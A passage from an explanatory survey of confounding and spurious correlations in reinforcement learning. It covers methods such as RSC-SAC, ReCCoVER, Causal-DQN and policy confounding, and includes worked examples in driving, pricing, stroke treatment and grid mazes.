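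They describe this with a state-confounded decision process. At each step, a hidden variable $c_t$ with distribution $P^c$ influences the different parts of the next state:

$$s^i_{t+1} \sim P^i(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t, c_t)$$

Here $s^i$ is the $i$-th state variable. The reward depends only on the state and the action, so the hidden variable changes which states the agent encounters but not how good an action is in a given state. A robust agent maximises its total reward under the worst distribution of $c_t$ within a set distance of the training distribution.

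Older robust methods protect against small, unstructured changes to the state or how it develops. For the car, this might mean a slightly darker day with slightly fewer cars, which is still close to the training data. Changing the hidden cause can instead produce a combination that never occurred in training, such as a dark road full of cars. Ding and colleagues prove that in some tasks with $T$ steps and a reward of at most 1 per step, the older kind of robust policy earns at least $T/8$ less in the worst case, however much noise it was designed for. The theorem requires a large shift in the hidden cause, and its proof uses specially constructed tasks, so it doesn't show how common such gaps are.

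The agent can't observe the hidden cause, so their algorithm, RSC-SAC, imitates a change in it by swapping values between recorded states. To alter variable $i$ in a state, it takes the value from the record $k$ with the largest

$$\frac{(s_t^i - s_k^i)^2}{\sum_{j \neq i}(s_t^j - s_k^j)^2}$$

This picks a record that differs greatly in variable $i$ but is otherwise similar. Suppose a state has brightness 0.9, traffic 0.8 and speed 0.5. A record with brightness 0.1, traffic 0.2 and speed 0.5 scores 0.64/0.36, or about 1.8. A record with brightness 0.7, traffic 0.6 and speed 0.1 scores only 0.2. The algorithm therefore uses the first record's brightness to create a state with brightness 0.1, traffic 0.8 and speed 0.5, the busy night missing from training.

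A learned model with a causal graph predicts the next state and reward that would follow from this invented state. A penalty on the number of arrows in the graph discourages the use of unnecessary inputs. SAC then trains on a mixture of real and invented experience.

Ding and colleagues tested RSC-SAC on eight driving and robot-arm tasks. In four, which they call distraction tasks, a relevant variable correlated with an irrelevant one. In the other four, the composition tasks, two relevant variables correlated with each other. The table gives the rewards after they broke the correlation, scaled so that 1 is the reward ordinary SAC earned with the correlation intact.

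| Task | Type | Ordinary SAC | RSC-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Distraction | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| CarType | Distraction | 0.63 | 1.03 |
| Lift | Distraction | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Wipe | Distraction | 0.16 | 0.85 |
| Behavior | Composition | 0.13 | 1.02 |
| Crossing | Composition | 0.81 | 1.04 |
| Stack | Composition | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| Door | Composition | 0.08 | 0.61 |

RSC-SAC lost little performance when the correlation still held, scoring between 0.92 and 1.06, but it learned more slowly. Some older robust methods did worse than ordinary SAC after the change. In Crossing, for example, training with random noise on the states reduced the score from 0.81 to 0.47.

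Penalising the first-layer weights of ordinary SAC's networks, which encourages the networks to drop inputs, helped in the distraction tasks but not in the composition tasks. In the Door task, for instance, the positions of the handle and the door are correlated, and the robot needs both. Selecting inputs cannot remove that correlation, so the agent needs experience, real or invented, in which the two positions vary separately.

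Swapping values can also break a real causal connection and create an impossible state, such as a handle floating away from its door. Performance was good when between 20% and 70% of the training data were altered, but it collapsed above 80%, even in the original environment. Ding and colleagues tested the algorithm only on states with few variables, so they don't know whether it would work with camera images.

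### Removing misleading inputs by hand

If designers know which inputs are misleading, they can leave them out. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues tested this in CartPole by adding eight spurious features to the usual four variables. The extra features helped predict the best action during training but were random noise in the test. One PPO agent received all 12 inputs, while the other, called CausalPPO, received only the original four.

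| Version of CartPole | All inputs, training | All inputs, test | Four inputs, training | Four inputs, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 416 | 15 | 500 | 500 |
| Longer pole | 460 | 23 | 487 | 487 |
| Heavier pole | 490 | 14 | 346 | 347 |

The agent with all the inputs lost at least 95% of its score when the hints disappeared, while CausalPPO's score hardly changed. But the designers gave CausalPPO the right four features from the start, so it didn't discover which ones were spurious. The experiment therefore shows how much damage the misleading features do and that excluding them prevents it, but not that an agent can identify them.

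Excluding a shortcut can also lower an agent's score while the shortcut still works. With the heavier pole, the agent that used the hints scored 490 while they were reliable, and CausalPPO scored 346. Someone who compared the two only in training would have chosen the agent that later failed.

### Testing a trained agent by changing its inputs

Designers who don't know which inputs are misleading can test a trained agent by changing those inputs. A correlation in the training data can't protect the agent if someone sets one of the correlated variables from outside. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, turn this idea into a procedure with four steps:

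1. Find the critical states, where the value estimate is higher than in any state the agent could reach with one action. These are often moments just before a large reward.
2. Train a second network that can act on different subsets of the features. Each training episode uses a random subset and hides the other features.
3. In each critical state, set one feature to a different value, and keep the altered state if the agent has rarely or never seen it. With the threshold used in the experiments, this means at most once.
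4. Let the original agent and the subset policies act from the altered state for a few steps. If the original agent does much worse than one of the others, report that it relies on a spurious correlation there.

The comparison in the last step is necessary because an agent can also fail when the altered task is too hard. For example, every policy will fail if someone moves the goal out of reach. But if a policy that can't see a certain feature succeeds where the original agent fails, that feature probably misled the agent.

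Gajcin and Dusparic tested this on a version of Taxi in which a description of the passenger nearly always indicates the destination. They made an agent rely on the description by scrambling the destination during training. The procedure found 16 critical states and reported a problem in four of them, one drop-off for each possible destination. It reported none at the pickups, where the destination doesn't matter yet.

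In the second test, a car had to stop at a traffic light behind another vehicle. The researchers trained the agent to copy that vehicle and ignore the light. ReCCoVER detected a problem when the light was red but the vehicle ahead drove on. A policy that ignored the vehicle's movement stopped correctly, but it would be dangerous in general because at a green light the agent has to know whether the vehicle ahead is moving. The agent should therefore ignore this input only when the light is red.

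The researchers retrained both agents to use the suggested features in the states concerned, and ReCCoVER then detected no problems. In the traffic task, they also let the vehicle ahead run red lights during retraining. The improvement may therefore come partly from more varied experience, as it did in CoinRun, and not only from the change of features.

These are small demonstrations with agents the researchers had confused on purpose, so they already knew which correlation to look for. They considered only four subsets of features in Taxi and three in the traffic task, and a task with many features would have too many subsets to try. They also had to work out by hand which parts of the task each problem affected. The procedure looks only at peaks of the agent's own value estimate, so it can miss a problem elsewhere, including one caused by errors in that estimate.

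## What if an unrecorded cause shaped both past actions and their results?

The agents that went wrong in CoinRun and Taxi had collected their own training data. In medicine and business, an agent usually has to learn from records of people's decisions, such as doctors' treatments or a company's prices. Those people may have based their decisions on something that nobody recorded. If it also affected the results, it is a hidden confounder, and an action's apparent value includes the confounder's effect.

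Suppose half of a hospital's patients look pale. Doctors give intravenous fluid to 80% of the pale patients and 20% of the others. Fluid raises survival from 50% to 60% among the pale patients and from 80% to 90% among the rest. Nobody records paleness. In the records, 66% of the patients who received fluid survived, compared with 74% of those who didn't, so fluid seems to lower survival by eight points when it actually raises it by ten. An agent that relied on these records would stop giving fluid, and overall survival would fall from 70% to 65%.

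If the records included paleness, the back-door adjustment would give the right answer.

### Three conditions on the state

Andersen and Zhao (2025), in *A Graphical Approach to State Variable Selection in Off-policy Learning*, work out which choices of state avoid this problem. They note that it rarely arises in games and simulators, where the designers specify the state, and the recorded actions depend only on that state.

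Let $A_t$ be the action at step $t$ and $X_t$ everything observed between $A_{t-1}$ and $A_t$. The state $S_t$ may contain anything on record before $A_t$, including old readings and past actions. $N_{t+1}$ stands for the rewards and state variables that first appear after $A_t$. In the causal diagram, a two-headed arrow between two variables represents a hidden common cause, and the blocking rules of d-separation carry over to such arrows. The conditions are:

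1. **Nested states:** $S_t \subseteq S_{t-1} \cup \{A_{t-1}\} \cup X_t$. Once a variable has dropped out of the state, it can't come back.
2. **Memorylessness:** $S_t$ separates $N_{t+1}$ from all earlier states and actions that are not in $S_t$. This is the Markov assumption, stated for the diagram.
3. **Dynamic back-door condition:** for every $k \le t$, $S_k$ blocks every path from $A_k$ to $N_{t+1}$ that starts with an arrow into $A_k$. No common cause, recorded or hidden, may link an action to any later result once the state at the time of the action is known.

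If all three hold, one can calculate how a new policy $g$ would perform from records of the old one. The probability of any sequence of actions and new variables under $g$ is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\Big[P(n_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\; g(a_t \mid s_t)\Big] \times P(r_{T+1} \mid s_T, a_T)$$

The calculation takes every factor except $g$ from the records, so it keeps the recorded rewards and transitions and replaces only the decision rule. It also requires that the old decision-makers had some chance of taking every action in every state, and that the state includes any intermediate rewards that count.

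The back-door condition covers all later results because a hidden cause can act with a delay. Suppose a shipping manager hears in week 1 of a strike that will reduce bookings in week 3, and lowers the price that week. If the state in week 2 includes the week 1 price, that state can satisfy the first two conditions, and nothing confounds the week 2 price. But the low price in week 1 will seem to have caused the poor bookings in week 3. Andersen and Zhao prove that checking each action against only the next step is enough if states never include the previous action.

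### Which variables should set the price of a container?

Andersen and Zhao illustrate the conditions with a company that sells container slots on weekly ships. Each week its staff set a price $A_t$ and then receive bookings $B_{t+1}$, earning $A_t B_{t+1}$ in revenue. In the basic version, the staff look at the previous price and bookings when setting the price, and the state $\{A_{t-1}\}$ satisfies all three conditions. Three small changes to this example have very different consequences.

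The staff hear by word of mouth what competitors charge, but they don't record it. Those prices influence both the company's own price and how many customers book with it, so the diagram now includes the two-headed arrow $A_t \leftrightarrow B_{t+1}$. No recorded variable lies on this path, so no choice of state can block it, and the company can't work out from its records what a new pricing policy would earn.

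**Lagged prices.** Customers remember last week's price when they decide whether to book, but the staff ignore past prices when they set new ones. There is no confounding, so even an empty state satisfies the back-door condition. But it violates memorylessness because last week's price helps predict this week's bookings. Adding last week's price, $A_{t-1}$, to the state solves the problem.

**Route capacity.** The company adjusts the ships' capacity $C_t$ to a market trend that also affects bookings. Port congestion also reduces capacity, and it raises the price by raising costs. Neither the trend nor the congestion is recorded, so the diagram contains $A_t \leftrightarrow C_t \leftrightarrow B_{t+1}$. Capacity is a collider on this path, so the path stays blocked unless the state includes capacity. The state $\{A_{t-1}\}$ leaves capacity out and is again valid.

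Using capacity as an input can make price appear to affect bookings when it doesn't. In an invented example, suppose the market is weak in half of all weeks and the port is congested in half, independently. Capacity is low if either happens, and the price is high when the port is congested and low otherwise. A strong market brings 100 bookings and a weak one 60, whatever the price. Over all weeks, bookings average 80 at either price, so price correctly appears to have no effect. In low-capacity weeks, a low price means the port was not congested, so the market must have been weak and there were 60 bookings. A high price means the port was congested, so the market was weak only half the time and bookings average 80. An agent that takes capacity as an input would conclude that a higher price attracts customers in low-capacity weeks.

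The methods that select variables by how well they predict the reward would probably keep capacity, because it predicts bookings. When the data records other people's decisions, a designer also has to ask what influenced those decisions.

### Learned policies that did worse than the staff

Andersen and Zhao tested such mistakes in a more realistic simulation, in which the company publishes a price two weeks before each departure and updates it a week later. The agent's state contained the last initial price, its bookings, and the staff's current and previous estimates of demand. A standard algorithm, policy iteration, learned from 100,000 simulated runs of 500 weeks each, or almost a million years of records, so a shortage of data can't explain the failures. The table compares the learned policies with the simulated staff whose decisions supplied the data.

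| Simulated market | Strength of the change | Original state | Corrected state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | – | +4.4% | +4.4% |
| Hidden demand persists over time | 0.1 | +4.4% | None exists |
| | 0.5 | +4.3% | None exists |
| | 0.9 | +0.1% | None exists |
| Customers look for price cuts | 1 | −9.3% | +10.1% |
| | 2 | −15.0% | +25.7% |
| | 4 | −15.5% | +62.0% |
| Staff know competitors' prices | 1 | +9.7% | None exists |
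| | 3 | −2.3% | None exists |
| | 5 | −3.4% | None exists |

When customers look for price cuts, the previous updated price affects both the staff's next update and the bookings. This confounder is recorded, and adding just this variable to the state turned a loss of 15.5% into a gain of 62%. When demand persists, the only valid state would be the full history, which is impractical over 500 weeks.

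The results for competitors' prices are mixed. With weak confounding, the learned policy still beat the staff by nearly 10%, so breaking a condition doesn't always do harm. But a company couldn't tell from its records whether its case matched the row with the gain or one of the rows with a loss.

### Planning for the worst case

When nobody measured the confounder, the data can only limit an action's value to a range, which statisticians call partial identification. For the patients who received fluid, the records show whether they survived. For everyone else, the result of giving fluid is unknown. Assuming they would all have died gives the lower limit, and assuming they would all have survived gives the upper limit.

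In the invented hospital, half of the patients received fluid, and 66% of that half survived. Survival must therefore lie between 33% and 83% if everyone receives fluid, and between 37% and 87% if no one does. The true figures, 75% and 65%, lie inside these ranges.

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extend this reasoning to sequences of decisions. In their confounded decision process, a hidden variable may influence the recorded action, the reward and the next state at every step. If rewards can't fall below $r_{\min}$, the optimal action value is at least

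$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = P(a \mid s)\Big[\tilde{R}(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde{P}(s' \mid s,a)\max_{a'}\underline{Q}(s',a')\Big] + \big(1 - P(a \mid s)\big)\Big[r_{\min} + \gamma \min_{s'}\max_{a'}\underline{Q}(s',a')\Big]$$

This is a causal Bellman equation. $P(a \mid s)$ is the share of visits to state $s$ in which the demonstrator, whose decisions were recorded, took action $a$, and $\tilde{R}$ and $\tilde{P}$ are the average reward and the transition probabilities for those visits. For the remaining visits, the equation uses the lowest possible reward and the worst possible next state. A policy that maximises this lower bound has a guaranteed minimum performance.

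Their algorithm, Causal-DQN, builds the bound into a deep Q-network. It uses each record to update the value of every action, whereas an ordinary DQN updates only the value of the action taken. The recorded action gets the usual Q-learning target. The others get $r_{\min}$ plus the discounted value of the worst state, which the algorithm approximates by sampling possible states at random and taking the lowest estimate.

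### Twelve games with part of the screen hidden

To test this, Li and colleagues had a strong agent, the demonstrator, play 12 Atari games with a full view of the screen while a learner watched with part of the screen masked. In Pong, the mask hid the opponent and the score. The demonstrator tended to hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so centre shots looked more effective to the learner than they were. The table gives final scores in six of the games. Every agent except the demonstrator played with the mask in place.

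| Game | Demonstrator | DQN, learning by playing | DQN, learning by watching | Causal-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.8 | −20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
| Boxing | 89.0 | −0.6 | −9.8 | 71.5 |
| Breakout | 219 | 2 | 1 | 131 |
| Gopher | 5,481 | 289 | 752 | 7,327 |
| MsPacman | 2,317 | 1,192 | 882 | 1,748 |
| Seaquest | 1,412 | 237 | 282 | 980 |

Across 12 games, Causal-DQN averaged 104% of the demonstrator's score, compared with 13% for the DQN that played and 10% for the one that watched. A version of the watching DQN with memory averaged 9%. In Gopher, where the player protects carrots from a tunnelling gopher, the demonstrator tracked the gopher's movements underground. Causal-DQN couldn't see the tunnels, so it waited near the centre until the gopher started to dig its way out, and it scored more than the demonstrator.

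These differences are large, but the games suited the method. Li and colleagues masked the parts of the screen that the demonstrator looked at, and they point out that a player can win Pong without seeing those parts. The test therefore gives little evidence about tasks in which the hidden variable is essential. Training was also short, at 1 million steps, while the DQN that played for itself started to improve after about 3 million.

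The bound also gives lower values to actions the demonstrator took less often, which keeps the learner's behavior close to that of a very good player. The main comparison included only versions of DQN, so some of the gain may come from this implicit imitation rather than from the treatment of confounding.

### What caution costs

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an action that the demonstrator took in 10% of cases can't have a one-step lower bound above 0.1, even if it succeeded every time. This pessimism can compound over many steps. Suppose an action always earns 1 and leads back to the same state, so it is worth 100 at a discount factor of 0.99. Suppose also that the demonstrator took it 90% of the time and that the task contains a dead end worth 0. The lower bound $v$ assumes that in the other 10% of cases the action would have earned 0 and led to the dead end, so $v = 0.9(1 + 0.99v)$,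 which gives about 8.3.

The action with the highest guaranteed minimum isn't necessarily a good choice either. In the hospital, the worst-case rule leads to withholding fluid, because that guarantees at least 37% survival, compared with 33% for giving it. Survival would then be 65%, above the guarantee but below the 70% that the doctors already achieved. The worst-case approach makes most sense when a bad outcome is much more serious than a missed improvement, or when the demonstrator's usual actions are good.

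An agent that can later gather its own experience has less need for pessimism. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) uses the opposite bound, an upper limit on each state's value, to direct exploration in small tasks. Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, extend this to robots with continuous movements. The upper bound assumes the highest reward and the best next state wherever the demonstrator acted differently. The agent then trains on

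$$r' = r + \gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

where $\phi(s)$ is the learned upper bound. The extra terms reward moves towards states that might be valuable, but they don't change which policies are optimal. A poor bound can therefore slow learning without changing what the agent should learn.

In continuous control, any exact movement has probability zero, so $P(a \mid s)$ can't be used directly. Juliani and colleagues replace it with a probability density and search for the best state nearby rather than anywhere. Their proofs cover the exact equation but not these approximations.

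They created 18 test tasks by removing variables from the observations of simulated robots, while the recorded demonstrators had seen everything. The base learner was SAC, one of the off-policy methods in the distractor experiments. Some of the scores were:

| Robot and missing input | SAC | SAC with memory | SAC with causal shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, thigh angle | 1,450 | 2,432 | 2,762 |
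| Hopper, all joint and torso angles | 304 | 460 | 305 |
| HalfCheetah, forward velocity | 896 | 7,939 | 1,103 |
| Ant, forward velocity | 3,084 | 994 | 3,389 |

Causal shaping improved on plain SAC by 29% on average, with a median gain of 9%. Shaping with values from CQL (conservative Q-learning), which doesn't allow for hidden confounders, reduced scores by 15%. On Hopper, causal shaping helped more when the missing variable was more informative about later rewards, but it didn't help once all the angles were removed. Scores also varied a lot between training runs. Memory worked much better on HalfCheetah, probably because an agent can work out its velocity from successive positions, but memory failed in the more complex tasks. If the agent's own history reveals the hidden variable, inferring it is better than allowing for every possible value.

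Camera images create the same problem when the demonstrator had information that the images lack. In *Causal Flow Q-Learning for Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2026), the demonstrators controlled a robot arm using the exact positions of coloured cubes, while the learner saw only a blurred front view with parts hidden. Existing methods lost up to about 80% of their success rate when they learned from such images instead of exact positions.

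Causal Flow Q-Learning trains several value networks and a classifier $D(s,a)$ that estimates how closely an action matches what the demonstrator would have done. It rates the action by

$$D(s,a)\,\bar{Q}(s,a) + \big(1 - D(s,a)\big)\min_i Q_i(s,a)$$

where $\bar{Q}$ is the average of the networks' estimates. For unfamiliar actions, the algorithm uses the most pessimistic network instead of the worst state anywhere. This avoids the extreme caution of the original bound, but networks trained on the same confounded data can all be too optimistic, so the guarantee no longer strictly applies. Over 25 tasks, the success rate was about 1.2 times that of the same method without the causal change. In the five tasks with a single cube it rose from 65% to 81%, although ReBRAC, a method with simpler policies and no allowance for confounding, reached 82%.

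### An apparent improvement in stroke treatment

Researchers can test a learned policy by running it in a game or simulator, but with medical records they usually have to estimate its value from the same data, so the estimate can be confounded too. *Position* (2024), a critique of reinforcement learning for treatment decisions, reports more than 17,000 evaluations on sepsis records. The results changed considerably with the evaluation method and the definition of the decision process, and random policies sometimes scored higher than learned ones.

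*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) examines one such result. The data come from a South Korean registry of 129,033 stroke patients. The main analysis uses the 44,894 who were admitted after guidelines changed in 2018. The agent chose twice, in the acute phase and at discharge, among six combinations of statins, which lower cholesterol, and drugs that prevent blood clots. Its state had 421 variables. The reward depended mainly on a disability score three months later, which runs from 0 to 6, with higher scores being worse.

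Rhee tried five families of algorithms and 14 reward designs, though not every combination. With a common reward, Rhee found no evidence that any family improved on the doctors. The detailed comparison of rewards used one algorithm, CQL. Rhee estimated each policy's value with fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a separate value function for that fixed policy. Estimates read directly from the learner's own network were 5 to 131 times as large.

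Patients who arrive with severe strokes get more intensive treatment and also have worse outcomes, so the reward partly measures how ill they were at the start. This weakens the evidence for the learned policy's apparent gain over the doctors, which was 0.0069 (p = 0.048) with a standard reward and 0.0101 (p = 0.0002) with an added penalty for early deterioration. Rhee therefore trained a model to predict each patient's disability score from information recorded before treatment. Subtracting the prediction leaves a reward for doing better than expected.

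| Reward | Apparent gain over doctors | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month score, standard | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| Three-month score, with deterioration penalty | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Three-month score, minus prediction | +0.0033 | 0.132 |
| Both score and penalty, minus predictions | +0.0025 | 0.291 |
| One-year score, standard | +0.0133 | 0.001 |
| One-year score, minus prediction | −0.0004 | 0.843 |

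Rhee calls this reward-embedded confounding. To locate it, Rhee adjusted the two parts of the reward separately. Adjusting only the disability score turned the gain of 0.0101 into a loss of 0.0065. Adjusting the deterioration penalty as well raised the estimate to 0.0025, but this second change was not statistically significant.

The three-month comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the adjustment, because the standard reward also included a penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery, which the adjusted reward omitted. The one-year comparison is better evidence because its two rewards differ only in whether they subtract each patient's predicted score or the average score.

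In theory, subtracting the prediction shouldn't change the difference between policies, because it depends only on facts from before treatment and so changes every policy's true value by the same amount. If the estimated difference disappears, the original estimates combined the effect of severity with the effect of treatment. One possible reason is that the agent's state, which used only 421 variables compared with the prediction's 743, lacked information about severity that influenced the doctors. Errors in fitting the value functions could have the same effect.

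The E-value, a common check for hidden confounding, would have missed this. It measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be related to both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. The gain of 0.0101 had an approximate E-value of 18.37, which suggests that only an implausibly strong confounder could account for it. But the check considers only factors outside the records, and much of the problem here came from recorded severity, which entered through the reward.

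The adjustment may also remove some real benefit, up to 27% of it by Rhee's more conservative estimate. Even without the adjustment, the gain is only 0.0101, about 6% of the smallest clinically important difference (one point on the disability scale, or about 0.167 in these units). A separate analysis of repeat strokes found no significant difference between treatments.

The registry is a limited test of sequential decision-making, since 98.3% of the state variables didn't change between the two decisions. The hospitals also followed the guidelines closely, which left little room for improvement. Rhee recommends that similar studies use fitted Q-evaluation, check that the records contain enough of the actions the new policy would take, and test for confounding by unrecorded variables and within the reward. They should then compare their results with those of simpler causal methods and across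 subgroups of patients. Rhee derived this checklist from a single registry, and nobody has validated it elsewhere.

Worst-case bounds would be little help for a rarely used treatment. Doctors prescribed an anticoagulant without a statin to only 2.5% of these patients, so a bound on its value for the whole group would have to assume the outcome for the other 97.5%. Rhee suggests a randomised trial instead, with particular attention to severe strokes, where the estimated effects of treatment were largest. A trial assigns drugs at random, so nothing the doctors noticed can influence who gets which drug.

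## How does an agent's own behaviour create false correlations, and what weakens them?

An agent that collects its own data is protected against hidden confounding much as a randomised trial is, because it picks each action from its own inputs. But its actions also determine which situations it sees next, and a fixed routine can make otherwise unrelated variables correlated. Someone who takes the bus only to get to work may get off at the office on a Sunday, because they have previously been on that bus only on working days.

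Suau and colleagues use the term "policy confounding" for correlations between state variables, or between them and the reward, that exist only because the agent follows a particular policy. The agent creates these misleading patterns itself, often by getting better at its task, whereas in CoinRun the designers created the pattern by putting the coin at the end of every training level.

### The Frozen T-Maze

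In Suau and colleagues' main example, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and must walk right to the goal of the same colour. It receives a reward of +1 for reaching the correct goal, −1 for reaching the wrong goal, and −0.1 for every step. The agent always observes its location. It sees the signal only in the starting cell, but it can remember past observations.

An agent that wanders at random has to remember the signal, because it could reach any later cell after either colour. A trained agent may settle on one short route for each colour, such as the upper route after green and the lower route after purple. If the two routes don't overlap, the agent's location reveals the signal. An agent on the upper route must have seen green, so it can forget the signal and still reach the correct goal every time.

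Agents trained with PPO were tested in the same maze with a patch of ice added in the middle, which makes them slip from the upper route to the lower one or the reverse. Slipping shouldn't matter to an agent that remembers the signal, but the trained agents could no longer choose the correct goal. The ice didn't take them anywhere new, since an agent could have walked the same path in the original maze.

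To check that the agents ignored the signal, the researchers switched it from green to purple in the observations an agent had received and measured how much the agent's action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the switch had a strong effect in the upper right cell, near the goals. By 100,000 steps this effect had disappeared, and the signal mattered only in the starting cell. The agents had therefore learned to use the signal when choosing a goal, and further training removed this ability.

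Suau and colleagues use the term out-of-trajectory generalisation for an agent's ability to act well after leaving its usual route. In their example, an office robot fetches coffee by a direct corridor and makes copies in the printer room. One day someone blocks the corridor, so the robot goes for coffee through the printer room and comes back with copies. The robot has seen the printer room and has carried out coffee orders, but it has never been in the printer room during a coffee order. Asking it to fetch a glass of water would be a different test, because it has never done that task.

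### States that are sufficient under only one policy

In the maze, the location and the initial signal form a minimal state. Under the trained policy, after the first step, the location alone correctly predicts the reward and the next location in every situation the agent visits. Suau and colleagues call such a set of variables $\pi$-Markov, meaning it is a sufficient state as long as the agent follows the policy $\pi$.

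They define policy confounding with the do-operator. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the variables the agent keeps from the full state $s$. The policy confounds this choice if, for some states and actions,

$$R^\pi(\Phi(s), a) \neq R^\pi(do(\Phi(s)), a)$$

or if the same inequality holds for the probabilities of the next $\Phi(s')$. The left side is the reward in the situations that the agent visits under $\pi$. On the right side, someone sets the kept variables from outside, and every state with those values counts, including states the agent never visits. At the green goal, the left side is +1, because the trained agent goes there only after a green signal. The right side can be +1 or −1, because an agent placed at the green goal might have seen either colour.

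The signal determines which goal gives the reward. If the agent acts on the signal, the signal also determines where the agent walks, so the agent's location becomes correlated with the correct goal. In a causal diagram, the signal is a common cause of both, but the arrow from signal to location exists only because of the policy. If the agent moved at random, the arrow and the correlation would both disappear.

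Suau and colleagues prove that if a set of variables is sufficient under $\pi$ but leaves out part of a minimal state, then $\pi$ confounds it. The proof is by contradiction. If $\pi$ did not confound the set, its variables would predict rewards and transitions equally well in all states, visited or not. The set would then be sufficient under every policy, so the minimal state would contain a variable that could be removed, which contradicts the definition of a minimal state.

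A policy can also make an irrelevant variable look sufficient. Suppose an agent always starts in the same cell and follows a fixed route around some penalty cells. It can then work out its exact location from the number of steps it has taken, so a clock can replace location as an input. The clock is useless to an agent that moves at random. Song and colleagues (2020), cited by Suau and colleagues, found a similar result in a more complex setting, where game-playing agents used the timer or background clouds to track their progress through a level.

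### Why better behaviour hides the key

The key corridor shows how learning itself produces the correlation. In cell 6, beside the door, moving right is worth 0.99 with the key and −0.01 without it. If the agent has the key on 99 of every 100 visits, an estimate that ignores the key gives

$$0.99 \times 0.99 + 0.01 \times (-0.01) = 0.98$$

This estimate is nearly correct on 99 visits and badly wrong on one. If the agent held the key on half its visits, the estimate would be 0.49 and would be wrong by 0.5 every time. The average squared error, which the network is trained to reduce, is 0.0099 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. Taking the key into account therefore reduces the error about 25 times less when the agent nearly always has the key.

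An agent with the 0.98 estimate moves right whether or not it has the key. If someone starts it in cell 6 without the key, it walks to the door and earns −0.01 instead of going back for the key and earning 0.87.

An agent that plays better sees fewer examples of what happens in cell 6 without the key. Suau calculated that an agent that moves at random has the key on 83.2% of its visits to that cell, because training episodes start close to the key. The figure rises to 98.2% for an agent that chooses the best action 70% of the time, and to 99.9% for one that does so 90% of the time.

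This would do little harm to an agent with a table of values. The table has a separate entry for being in cell 6 without the key, and that entry doesn't change if the agent stops visiting that state. In a neural network, all states share the same weights, so training on the usual route can change the estimates for states off that route. Suau and colleagues expect the problem mainly late in training, when the agent has committed to one policy and most of its data come from the same few routes.

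### Training on more varied experience

If a narrow set of routes causes the problem, training on a wider set should help. Suau and colleagues tested this in three small grid worlds, with 10 random seeds each. Two were the Frozen T-Maze and the version of the key corridor in which the agent must remember whether it has collected the key. The third was Diversion, in which the agent observes its row and column, but its best route never leaves the top row. It can therefore learn to ignore the row, and it fails when a sign forces it down to the bottom row.

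They compared PPO, which learns only from its current policy's data, with DQN, which learns from a replay buffer of past experience. In one test they reduced DQN's buffer from 100,000 experiences to 10,000. In another they kept the small buffer but had DQN take random actions 10% of the time even late in training, when it would normally stop exploring. PPO has no fixed exploration rate, so they made the environment replace its chosen action with a random one 20% of the time. The table shows how the agents did when forced off their usual route.

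| Training | Frozen T-Maze | Key corridor | Diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Improves, then declines | Improves, then declines | Improves, then declines |
| DQN, 100,000 experiences | Optimal | Optimal | Optimal |
| DQN, 10,000 experiences | Declines | Worse than with the large buffer | Worse than with the large buffer |
| DQN, 10,000 experiences, continued exploration | Generalises | No improvement | Improves |
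| PPO, 20% random actions | No decline | No improvement | Improves |

The comparison of buffer sizes is the clearest evidence for the explanation because only the buffer size differs, whereas PPO and DQN differ in many ways besides where their data come from. A standard buffer discards its oldest data first, so a small one soon contains only experience from recent, very similar policies. It loses the records of early, unskilled behaviour, which are the ones that show what happens off the usual route.

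Random actions probably failed in the key corridor because they rarely produce the situation the agent needs to see. With two possible moves, replacing one action in five with a random one makes only about one move in ten wrong. In Suau's later version of the corridor, an agent with that error rate still has the key on 99.9% of its visits to cell 6, because arriving without it would take several wrong moves close together. In the Frozen T-Maze, by contrast, a random move or two can be enough to switch routes.

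More noise would produce more of these visits, but enough noise changes which policy is best. For example, an agent that often stumbles should keep further from a cliff edge than one that doesn't. Suau and colleagues also point out that exploration may be unacceptable where mistakes are dangerous.

*Turning Sand to Gold* (2025), a paper on reusing past data, notes that experience from an old policy can also create misleading associations, because it may not reflect the states and actions the new policy will encounter. A large buffer helps because it mixes data from many policies whose correlations differ. A buffer filled by one old policy would only replace the new policy's correlations with the old one's.

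### How the advantage function helps

PPO can avoid the problem without any older data if its updates give more weight to the rare cases. PPO is a policy gradient method, which means that it adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ directly to increase the expected return $J$:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\; Q^\pi(s,a)\right]$$

Each action the agent takes becomes more likely in proportion to its value $Q$. In practice, most methods replace $Q$ with the advantage, the action's value minus the average value of the state, usually to make the updates less noisy. Suau shows that this also weakens policy confounding.

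Suppose the agent's value estimate depends only on its location. The average it subtracts in cell 6 then combines visits with and without the key. The $Q$ in the formula comes from the rewards that actually followed, so it still reflects whether the agent had the key. Suau proves that the resulting advantage equals

$$A(s,a) = \big(1 - P^\pi(s,a \mid \Phi(s))\big)\,\big(Q^\pi(s,a) - \tilde{Q}\big)$$

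Here $P^\pi(s,a \mid \Phi(s))$ is the share of this state and action among all cases that look the same to the value estimate, and $\tilde{Q}$ is the average value of the other cases. The more common a case is, the smaller its advantage.

Suppose the agent always moves right in cell 6 and has the key on 99 of 100 visits. The values with and without the key differ by 1. The formula multiplies this difference by 0.01 when the agent has the key and by 0.99 when it doesn't.

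| Case in cell 6 | Visits in 100 | Weight using $Q$ | Weight using the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the key | 99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Without the key | 1 | −0.01 | −0.99 |

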